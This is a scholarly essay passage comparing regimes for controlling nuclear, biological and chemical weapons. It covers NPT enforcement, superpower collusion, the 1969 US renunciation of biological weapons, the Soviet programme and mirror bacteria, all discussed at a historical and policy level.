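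Verdier tested the model on when countries ratified the NPT. In his final analysis of 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, he estimated how various conditions changed the rate at which countries still outside the treaty joined it. An enduring rivalry with a neighbour lowered the rate by 41 percent, and a superpower's formal promise of defence raised it by 71 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which can more easily afford a bomb, joined more slowly. American aid made very little difference.

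The finding on guarantees depends on treating Latin America separately. Members of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, were slow to join the NPT despite the American guarantee. Until Verdier allowed for this, neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically reliable effect. He has no ready explanation, but perhaps these countries felt less need for the NPT because they were already building a nuclear-free zone.

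The test is decent evidence that superpower protection made states more willing to give up the bomb. It cannot show why the superpowers offered protection, because Verdier assumes that the cartel values each unarmed state. Verdier also treats the cartel as a single player, though its two leading members were enemies.

### Why two enemies cooperated

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain that cooperation by combining two accounts of the regime. Some scholars had described it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else, and others as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither arrangement could have worked alone. A few states want the bomb whatever others do, and the superpowers can stop them only by working together, since a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other. Coercion takes substantial resources,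 so they can use it only if most states comply without it. Most states will comply only if they expect someone to stop the few that want the bomb. Hal Brands, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, considers that expectation crucial to restraint.

Coe and Vaynman also explain the timing. The superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each expected to gain by arming selected clients. Then France and China got the bomb and became much harder to lead. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear allies were more trouble than they had thought, and became willing to accept the burdens of enforcement.

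To test the theory, the two scholars collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT. The reactions broadly fitted their predictions. The scholars also documented the superpowers pressing other states to accept the treaty and withholding support from states that wanted the bomb. They call this "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states.

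An episode in August 1977 shows how nuclear powers could enforce nonproliferation. The Soviet Union told the United States that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the find, and South Africa closed the site after several Western governments put pressure on it. South Africa still built six bombs, but it never openly tested one.

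Cooperation failed in a more important case, China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, and Khrushchev showed no interest. Six years later, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and the Americans discouraged it. Each time, the superpower that was approached valued having China as a problem for its rival more than it feared the Chinese bomb.

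The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman have cause and effect partly reversed. In his review in Maddux and Macdonald, he argues that the superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union had become able to devastate the United States. Once both were vulnerable, they needed to calm the confrontation in Europe, and keeping the bomb from West Germany was part of that. He also complains that the theory divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, which leaves out the many in between, and that it does not explain why the superpowers pursued some states and left others alone.

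Nuti supports the point with Soviet documents that the historian Balazs Szalontai found. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the NPT, and a nuclear India might help balance China.

Much of this disagreement is about motive. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers were protecting their authority over their allies, which is an exclusivity benefit, while Nuti argues that they were trying to avoid a war that would destroy them. The Soviet documents favour Nuti's account, at least for Moscow, because a state guarding its privileges should have minded the Indian test more than the Soviet Union did.

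Ireland and other states had been calling for a nonproliferation treaty since the 1950s, before the superpowers decided that widespread proliferation was a serious risk (Gibbons 2021). Ireland had no nuclear weapons, so it was not seeking a treaty to protect a privileged position.

### Controlling the supply

A state that wants a bomb usually buys some of what it needs abroad. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* traces the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Without a cartel, a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose among 210 groups of four to compete for the sale, and sellers worried about losing it lower their prices or ask fewer questions about what a plant is for.

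She calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to restrain this competition. Their best method is a cartel of suppliers who all refuse to sell enrichment and plutonium plants and demand inspections on their other nuclear exports. Sanctions and air strikes work less well if the target can buy replacements. A cartel is easiest to run when there is only one great power, harder when there are two, and hardest when there are several. Intense rivalry between great powers also makes it harder.

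| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 0.4 |

South Africa's disarmament offset the last period's only newcomer, North Korea. The counts and periods are Gheorghe's, and the rates are calculated from them. The rates fit her theory but slightly overstate the support for it. The first seven states include the United States, which no other nuclear power existed to stop, and the Soviet Union and Britain, which had the bomb by 1952, when the nuclear market was only beginning to form. Without those three, and counting from 1955, the early rate falls to two per decade. There is still a decline, but it is now based on seven states in sixty years.

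Gheorghe and Verdier also disagree about the middle period. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe calls the group highly effective, and very few countries could buy an enrichment or plutonium plant afterwards. Verdier describes it as almost dormant. It did not meet for thirteen years, its members quarrelled over what they could sell, and between 1977 and 1991 countries joined the NPT at half the rate of other periods. Brazil and Argentina started weapons programmes in those years, and Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea began to cheat.

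Both results may be right, because they measure different things. A cartel can keep states from finishing a bomb without persuading them to stop trying. Verdier's result is weaker evidence about the cartel, because his statistical marker for 1977–1991 also captures everything else that changed in those years, including the collapse of détente.

The membership of the Suppliers Group is as important to the licensed-few model as the group's success. Its first seven members included West Germany, Japan and Canada, none of which had nuclear weapons. In Gheorghe's theory, the thwarters are great powers, and they matter because they can make suppliers obey. That ability depends more on economic and military power than on having nuclear weapons.

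The end of the Cold War was a natural test of the collusion argument, because one of the two partners disappeared. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that American nonproliferation policy then grew much stronger. When there were two superpowers, holdouts had been able to evade pressure from either. Superpower cooperation was therefore apparently a rather poor substitute for dominance. The result also fits the argument for a very small club, since a sole superpower has no one to shift the work to.

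### Exceptions for friends

Gavin calls the American effort to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons a strategy of "inhibition". He ranks it alongside containing communism and opening up the world economy as an aim of American policy since 1945. He sorts its tools into legal ones such as treaties, coercive ones such as sanctions, and assurances such as alliances. He thinks Washington used them on both friends and enemies, and that this general aim shaped even its policy towards Iran more than the character of the Iranian government did.

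American governments made large exceptions, however. In 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test its weapons nor declare them. The United States also sold Israel F-4 fighter jets without requiring it to join the NPT.

Pakistan received similar treatment after the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration gave Pakistan military aid throughout the 1980s. From 1985, Congress required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. The White House certified this until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

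In 2008 the Bush administration persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule against selling nuclear goods to states that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Suppliers had formed the group in response to India's first nuclear test. India kept its weapons and gained much of the civilian trade that the NPT offers to states that forgo them.

The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work Maddux and Macdonald review, see American policy in the first two cases as a continued effort to limit proliferation. After failing to stop Israel and Pakistan from getting the bomb, the United States asked them to keep their weapons hidden so that their neighbours would feel less pressure to follow. American officials also had reason to keep quiet, because exposing a violation they could not reverse might encourage others to break the rules.

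This defence works better for Israel, whose silence has probably made it easier for Arab governments to do without a bomb, than for Pakistan, which America was arming while its nuclear programme advanced. It does not apply to India in 2008, since India had tested openly ten years earlier. Nuti concludes that nonproliferation came second when it conflicted with a more urgent strategic aim, which fits all three cases better. He finds the same pattern in Moscow.

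The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow (2015) observes that because the regime has few formal penalties, states that punish violators nearly always choose whom to punish. He argues that they look for signs of what a violator wants, such as which other nonproliferation agreements it has joined, to judge whether punishment would work and how much harm the violation would do. Selective enforcement can therefore be sensible as well as biased. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to copy the regime, because excluded states will notice who escapes punishment.

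China went beyond tolerating proliferation. According to A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, in the early 1980s. By then China had had the bomb for nearly twenty years, but it had not joined the NPT and so broke no promise under it. China evidently accepted the loss of exclusivity because a nuclear Pakistan would keep India, their common rival, occupied.

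### How much was there to enforce?

Perhaps most governments never wanted the bomb, and people credit the nonproliferation regime with restraint that would have happened anyway. Only about thirty states have ever explored the option. An article in American Affairs describes states that could build the bomb but abstain for their own reasons. Spain and Japan are content with American protection, and Vietnam did not want to upset China.

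Brazil and Argentina held back from building nuclear weapons without much help from the nuclear powers. Tatiana Coutto attributes their restraint to trust-building measures that the two rivals devised themselves, when neither belonged to the NPT (discussed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*). They were in the prisoner's dilemma that Verdier describes, and resolved it without a cartel to reward or punish them.

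Japan's restraint, on the other hand, is partly a result of enforcement, since American protection is one of the tools Gavin lists. Threats can also produce restraint, which makes their effect hard to see. Nicholas Miller argued in a 2014 article that sanctions work best on states that depend on the United States, and that such states mostly never start a programme. Historians therefore find sanctions failing against the few states that did start one, because those states had the least to lose.

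Scholars have tried to measure the NPT's own effect with statistics, but states that do not want the bomb are the most likely to join, so members would have fewer weapons programmes even if the treaty did nothing. In a 2007 study, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were less likely to develop nuclear weapons. They found no sign that a growing membership restrained states in general, and doubted that the treaty had changed international politics. Verdier replies that they measured only the written treaty. Their study treated security guarantees, which did have a clear effect, as ordinary power politics, but Verdier considers them a central part of the regime.

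Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's preferences from the treaties it had joined, and compared NPT members with non-members whose preferences looked similar. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This method is clearly better than a simple comparison, but a government's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to its secret plans for a weapon.

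Kaplow (2014) asked why states obey a treaty more at some times than at others. He argues that each state wants to know whether the others are complying, and judges this from the regime's record. He tested this on violations of the nonproliferation rules and found strong evidence that a poor record leads to more violations later. Kaplow (2022) calls the regime's success "surprising" in *Signing Away the Bomb*. If he is right about why states obey, catching one cheat also reassures many other members, so the value of enforcement goes beyond preventing a single bomb.

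The treaty and the pressure behind it probably reduced proliferation. The evidence is weaker on how much of that reduction the nuclear powers caused. About thirty states explored the bomb; ten built it, and roughly twenty stopped before building it. Some, like South Korea and Taiwan, stopped under heavy American pressure, while others, like Sweden, decided largely for themselves. But Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, linked the decision to whether West Germany armed, and hoped a great-power agreement would spare him from making it.

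### Exclusivity or fear?

Most acts of enforcement fit either motive, since a government would try to disarm an enemy whether it wanted to keep its privileges or feared nuclear war. How it treats its allies is more revealing. In a 1992 document quoted in American Affairs, American planners warned that unchecked proliferation might tempt Germany and Japan to get the bomb to deter their neighbours, which could start them towards "global competition". The planners were worried about losing American primacy, which is an exclusivity motive.

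American pressure on Taiwan and South Korea supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. An ally with a bomb might ignore Washington, but it might also start a war and draw Washington in. The risk of such a war could be enough to make a government oppose an ally's bomb.

France and China provide better evidence, because each changed from an excluded state to a possessor. If possession creates the motive to enforce, both should have become enforcers soon after their first nuclear tests, in 1960 and 1964. But both stayed outside the NPT for decades. In the mid-1970s, France was still arranging to sell plutonium plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and China helped Pakistan some years later.

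A defender of the exclusivity argument can reply with Olson's point that small members of a group leave the work to large ones. This explains fairly well why a nuclear power would do nothing to stop proliferation, but not why it would give away a bomb design.

Several states without nuclear weapons have also done a great deal to stop their spread, although the argument implies that such states would do little. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, about eight months before Israel destroyed it. Iran had just gone to war with Iraq, so it had reason to fear an Iraqi bomb even though it had no nuclear monopoly to protect.

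The best evidence would come from a major power that gave up its nuclear weapons but kept its wealth, alliances and armed forces. If it then lost interest in nonproliferation, possession must have motivated its earlier efforts. No major power has disarmed in this way. The nearest case is South Africa, which dismantled its bombs, became a leading supporter of the NPT and helped to arrange the treaty's extension in 1995. But it is a weak substitute because it was never able to enforce nonproliferation worldwide.

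On the present evidence, possessing nuclear weapons was neither necessary nor sufficient to make a state enforce nonproliferation. States with global reach did most of the enforcing. They also had the bomb, but fear of nuclear war would have given them a motive even without it. Keeping the bomb exclusive was a real benefit, particularly for American leaders who wanted to keep their allies dependent, but it was one motive among several and often mattered less than rivalry with another great power. This undercuts the proposal to license a few possessors in order to create enforcers, since a powerful state that fears a weapon may police it without being allowed to keep it, and a licensed state may still help a friend to get one.

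### Iran, and whether the possessors still cooperate

The five recognised nuclear powers once worked together to restrict Iran's nuclear programme. Iran belongs to the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, but for years it hid parts of its enrichment programme from inspectors. Between 2006 and 2010 all five powers voted for four rounds of UN sanctions. In 2015 they and Germany reached an agreement under which Iran limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

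By 2025 the nuclear powers were divided over Iran. On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, with Russia and China among the three against. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

A model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe may help explain the timing. One state watches another's nuclear programme but can't see it clearly. If the two have no agreement, the watching state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Waiting may avoid an unnecessary war, but the other state could get a bomb unexpectedly, and poor information can lead to a war by mistake. Iran's case partly fits the model. The 2015 agreement had collapsed, the stock of enriched uranium was growing, and Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb. However, American intelligence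 had assessed in March that Iran was not building one.

The attacks damaged the plants but left inspectors knowing less. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. At the end of 2025, inspectors had not verified what had happened to it. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* named Iran as the country most likely to leave the NPT or to build a bomb in breach of it.

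In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Russia and China had proposed a six-month delay but lost the vote nine to four, and they refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

So two nuclear-armed states used force to stop a newcomer, while two others, Russia and China, opposed even economic pressure. An Iranian bomb would have made their nuclear status less exclusive too, but both had close ties with Iran and apparently cared more about resisting American power. Israel also fits the model poorly, because the treaty does not recognise it as a possessor and it had the most to fear from an Iranian bomb, being small and within range of Iranian missiles.

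Cooperation over North Korea has followed a similar course, though it started worse. According to Ford, when North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, China kept the Security Council from responding until the first North Korean test three years later. After that test, the United States, Russia and China voted together for increasingly severe sanctions, the last of them in December 2017, when American relations with Russia were already bad. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions, and China abstained.

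Several analysts think the United States, Russia and China could cooperate again. Petrovics (2026), in a Quincy Institute brief on superpower nuclear cooperation, argues that it still serves the interests of all three. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, judged the near-term prospects for American cooperation with Russia or China on nuclear risks to be "very dim", but saw no reason to think they would always be so. Petrovics may well be right about the interests, but in 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States had a common interest in stopping China from getting nuclear weapons, and that was not enough to stop it.

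The United States may also find it harder to enforce nonproliferation alone. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the sources of its past success are all declining, so it will have to "pay more" for each agreement with a state that might build a bomb. An essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations describes nonproliferation as voluntary self-restraint by states that feel safe largely because American power polices the international system, and warns that these allies could seek the bomb if that order fails.

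In Verdier's terms, when an ally stops trusting an American guarantee, the reward *a* shrinks, and the United States must either offer something else or threaten a larger penalty *d*. South Korea is an obvious place to watch. It gave up its French plutonium plant in the 1970s partly because American troops were staying, and in recent polls about seven in ten South Koreans have favoured a national bomb.

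## Biological weapons: a cheap weapon banned for everyone

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons, which are used to spread disease, and backed a British proposal to ban such weapons for all states. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in this field. If possessors try to keep others out, we would expect it to have defended that lead. It could have proposed a treaty like the NPT, which it had signed the year before.

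### What the weapons were worth to a nuclear power

The American programme began during the Second World War. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of it, and in April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, writes that Nixon wanted to use the decision to present himself as a peacemaker.

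The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the options in October. They considered the weapons unreliable and hard to control. Retaliation with disease would come too late to affect a battle, and in an all-out nuclear war it would add little to the destruction. They could find a military use for the milder, non-lethal kinds only against a poor and undefended enemy that could not escalate. They judged that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political damage and bring no military advantage to offset it. Every agency agreed except, possibly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services.

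The National Security Council's Review Group discussed the summary on 30 October (*NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked why the United States would need biological weapons in a war where it was already using nuclear ones. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, answered that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted. He also warned that a strict agreement on nuclear arms might leave the country facing a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match. His warning shows how much the case for renouncing biological weapons depended on the US nuclear arsenal.

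Earlier in the meeting, Kissinger had asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone had agreed that they could. The fullest study, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), concluded that even a state with limited modern industry could acquire crude weapons, and that doing so "need not be expensive". The American programme cost about $36 million a year. Biological weapons could therefore be very useful to a state with no other means of mass destruction, even though they were of almost no use to the United States.

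Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal and non-lethal biological weapons. It limited the programme to defensive research, which could include studying offensive methods only where defence required it. The United States kept its chemical weapons for retaliation.

### How possessing a weapon can spread it

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had been making a different argument for several years. In *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry*, Matthews (1966) reported him as saying that American policy could only encourage other countries to develop biological weapons. Meselson expanded on this in testimony to senators in April 1969, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed in *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969).

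Meselson argued that a weapon is harder to invent than to copy. The first country to build one needs money, skill and a long testing programme to find out whether it works. Later countries can skip much of that effort, and secrecy protects the results only for a time. He thought a small state was unlikely to develop biological weapons from scratch. It would also take a serious political risk unless the great powers had already made possession look legitimate. The great powers would therefore probably develop the weapons first and other countries would follow, unless the great powers deliberately refrained.

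The United States had largely answered the inventor's question in 1968, when large trials in the Pacific showed that biological weapons could be effective over wide areas. In the PBS interview *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, Meselson asked, "Why pioneer it for other people?" The United States already had a nuclear deterrent, and he worried that its scientists were developing a way for many other states to destroy the country.

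This argument contradicts the first premise of the licensed-few model, that a possessor's advantage comes from having a weapon others lack. Meselson agreed that the United States gained when others lacked biological weapons, but argued that it would gain just as much if it had none itself. In a letter, Meselson (2006) wrote that the overall utility of biological weapons to a state like the United States "would be negative", however many people they could kill.

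A simple inequality shows why a government might keep one weapon and renounce another. Let *v* be the value of its own stockpile, *L* its loss each time another state acquires the weapon, and *k* the number of extra states that acquire it because of its example. The stockpile is worth keeping only if

*v* > *k* × *L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 5 for both nuclear and biological weapons. A nuclear arsenal worth 100 is worth keeping unless it leads at least twenty extra states to acquire nuclear weapons. A biological arsenal worth 2 is not worth keeping if it creates more than a 40 percent chance of one extra possessor.

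The United States would lose 5 from each newcomer whether or not it had biological weapons, so it already had a reason to stop them. This weakens the case for licensing, whose supporters would subtract from *k* the newcomers that a possessor stops to protect its privilege. Meselson thought that possession would make stopping newcomers harder, because a government with its own programme is in a weak position to demand that others end theirs. The UN inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War support his view. The United States had gone without biological weapons for two decades but strongly backed the inspectors, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme.

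It is less clear how much this reasoning influenced Nixon. Meselson told Rezek, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that one of the two main arguments put to the president was that an American programme was incompatible with preventing proliferation. But when the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed the arguments against keeping a lethal capability, it gave only three: the weapons' effects were hard to control, they were not needed for deterrence, and keeping them limited American freedom in arms control talks. The group came closest to Meselson's argument when it discussed the British treaty. It said that if the United States was giving up the weapons anyway, the country would benefit from a promise by others to do the same. Meselson may have had other papers in mind, including those he wrote for Kissinger. The documents are stronger evidence that the weapons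 were nearly useless to a nuclear power than that Nixon gave them up to stop their spread.

*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, combines the two explanations. According to the review, American planners feared that hostile poor countries would adopt the weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and Nixon gave them up partly to suggest that they had little military use. The American trials had shown otherwise. Meselson also calls the idea that biological weapons don't work a myth, but a useful one, because governments that believe it have less reason to build them. A country could hardly have spread that message while keeping a stockpile.

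The argument applies best to weapons that are moderately difficult to make. The American example would hardly matter if biological weapons were trivially easy to make, and few states could follow it if they were as hard to make as nuclear weapons. Meselson calls them cheap only in comparison with nuclear weapons, since the American programme employed thousands of technical staff. As biotechnology improves, and as AI perhaps reduces the skill required, a great power's restraint will do less to keep biological weapons out of others' reach.

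### A ban without inspectors

Britain had proposed the treaty in 1968, in a working paper reprinted with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing. The British conceded that nobody could verify a ban in the usual sense, because medicine and veterinary science need the same organisms. They saw a choice between accepting an imperfect ban and doing nothing. American officials had similar doubts. Vannoy said at the October meeting that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether a country could produce the weapons. Kissinger added that it would be even harder to tell whether a plant was working on attack or defence.

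The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They may not keep equipment designed to use such agents as weapons, or help anyone else make these weapons. Members with stocks had to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use within nine months. The convention authorises no state to possess biological weapons, and makes no exception for states that had them before a cut-off date.

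The ban applies equally to every member, but some gave up more than others by accepting it. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT hardly needed biological weapons, while a poor state without nuclear weapons gave up what might have been its cheapest deterrent against those five. The ban therefore fits Trager's view that powerful states accept limits on weapons they can do without.

Because the definition depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972, but it also makes violations hard to prove, since a government can describe suspicious work as defensive. Even defensive work carries risks. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone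 could not establish where the anthrax came from.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten council members abstained.

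### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments entrusted with its official texts. It also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that hid much of the military work. By common estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s.

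In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* says the toll may have been as high as 300 and describes how the authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, and the CIA asked Meselson, a leading expert, to help assess the evidence. For some years he found the Soviet explanation plausible. He could not settle the question until he led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been, and in 1994 it reported that most had been downwind of a military biological facility on a single day.

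Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered offensive work to stop. Russia also submitted an account of the Soviet programme to the convention's other members. Meselson said in the PBS interview that it described plants the Soviet Union had kept on standby to produce weapons on demand. He thinks the convention has a gap because it does not expressly forbid building such plants. Ken Alibek, another former Biopreparat official, said the Soviet Union had actually produced and stockpiled weapons.

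Nobody has fully explained why the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after the United States ended its own. It knew in 1969 that it was behind, and may have thought the American renunciation was a trick to keep it there. It had some grounds for suspicion, since the CIA secretly kept a small stock in breach of Nixon's order. Meselson also suggests that the Soviet programme may have continued without senior leaders reviewing it, as the American one had for about fifteen years.

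Nixon's example did not restrain Moscow, and Iraq and South Africa also ran smaller programmes in the 1980s. Meselson believes that many more countries would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had continued its own. That is reasonable, but nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start.

Verdier's model of the nuclear regime helps to explain the Soviet cheating. If 99 violations in 100 go unnoticed, the rewards and punishments needed to stop a state from cheating are a hundred times as large as with perfect inspection. A treaty without inspectors therefore works mainly for states that do not much want the weapon. A state that does want it can gain the advantage of being the only one to have it by cheating while everyone else obeys the ban.

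### Would a licence have made the Soviet stockpile safer?

A defender of licensing could argue that the ban led the Soviet Union to hide its programme. If the Soviet Union had been allowed a declared stockpile, other governments could have negotiated limits on it, and officials at Sverdlovsk could have told doctors what they were treating.

But Soviet officials also hid accidents at weapons plants that no treaty banned. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works, also in the Urals, and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. A licence modelled on the NPT would not have brought in inspectors either, since that treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards at home. Limits on the stockpile would also have been hard to check, because satellites that could count missile silos could not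 measure what was in a laboratory's freezers.

A licence would also have made it harder for the United States to justify ending its programme. If both superpowers had kept their programmes, accidents or thefts could have happened in two programmes instead of one, and each country would have gone on improving weapons that others could copy. The ban also meant that when Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could complain that the Soviet Union had broken its promise, whereas they could have objected only to the size of a legal stockpile.

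American and British teams visited former Biopreparat sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories. A licensed stockpile would probably have been no safer than the secret one, and the licence might have given Russia a legal basis for keeping it. The Soviet case supports inspections more than it supports allowing some states to hold biological weapons.

### The convention in 2026

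Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and visits. The United States had already given up biological weapons but was still unwilling to let inspectors into its laboratories, and it rejected the protocol in July 2001. Wampler reports that the Bush administration doubted the protocol could detect cheating and feared it would expose defensive research and commercial secrets.

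The convention has nearly 190 members but still no inspectorate, only a support office with a handful of staff. A working group has been discussing compliance and verification since 2023, and the next review conference is due by the end of 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The main difficulty, which the British described in 1968, is that lawful and unlawful work can look alike, and a cheating state will not volunteer the data that would expose it.

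The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025), an American advisory body, noted that the State Department had identified Russia, North Korea and other countries as potentially running active biological weapons programmes, which Russia denies. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, whereas most of the nine states with nuclear weapons defend having them. Meselson told Rezek that merely admitting to possession would now expose a state to drastic international action. That stigma gives governments a reason to hide a programme, but it also denies them the prestige and open threats that make nuclear weapons attractive.

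### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the natural enemies of bacteria could not control it, so it might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They said nobody should build one or fund such work unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

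Several of them had worked towards such organisms themselves, so some of the leaders in the field were proposing to stop, as the United States had done in 1969. Stopping was easier for them because no government had a stockpile to give up or a military doctrine that relied on one. An organism that threatened everyone, including its makers, would also be a poor weapon to hold in reserve. A licensed few would therefore have little advantage to protect and almost no selfish reason to police the rest, while every state would have reason to fear the organism's release.

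Further meetings followed in 2025, including in Paris in June and Manchester in September. That year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Scientists disagree more about at what earlier point research should stop. Individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 paper did not propose prohibiting them. But some of the tools for making larger mirror molecules would also bring a complete organism closer. If research stopped only at the last step, a laboratory that had completed the earlier ones would be one step from making a mirror organism, much like the Soviet Union's standby plants, which were kept ready to make weapons.

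The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids anyone to make mirror bacteria as a weapon. But it permits work with a peaceful justification, so it would not forbid a scientist to make them out of curiosity, even though an accidental release could do as much harm as a deliberate one.

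## Chemical weapons: the rejected proposals to keep some stockpiles

President Nixon kept the American chemical weapons, such as mustard gas and nerve agents, when he gave up the biological ones in 1969. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical weapons in war but not making or storing them. In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Bernauer (1990) explains that some governments, particularly those of the United States and Britain, would not accept a complete ban as simple as the one on biological weapons, partly because chemical weapons had more military value.

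About forty states negotiated the ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Under their draft, each member would declare its stocks within thirty days, stop production at once and destroy everything over ten years. Only the Soviet Union and the United States admitted to having chemical weapons, but governments suspected another ten to twenty countries. Iraq was using them against Iran throughout these years and faced few consequences. A government that meant to obey the ban could reasonably ask what would protect it during those ten years. France, and then the United States, proposed keeping some of the weapons for a while.

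### France's security stocks

Pierre Morel, the French ambassador, presented France's *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance* (1987) on 16 June 1987. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Thirteenth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the proposal would have let any member hold a "security stock" of between 1,000 and 2,000 tons, the same amount for everyone. The stock would consist only of munitions filled with V-type nerve agents. A member could keep its stock until the end of the eighth year and would have to destroy it in the last two years. The member could also run one plant, under international control, to replace defective munitions.

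France feared that an enemy might attack a publicly declared depot in a crisis. It preferred that each holder list the locations of its stock, five at most, in a sealed envelope that would be opened only if another member demanded an inspection.

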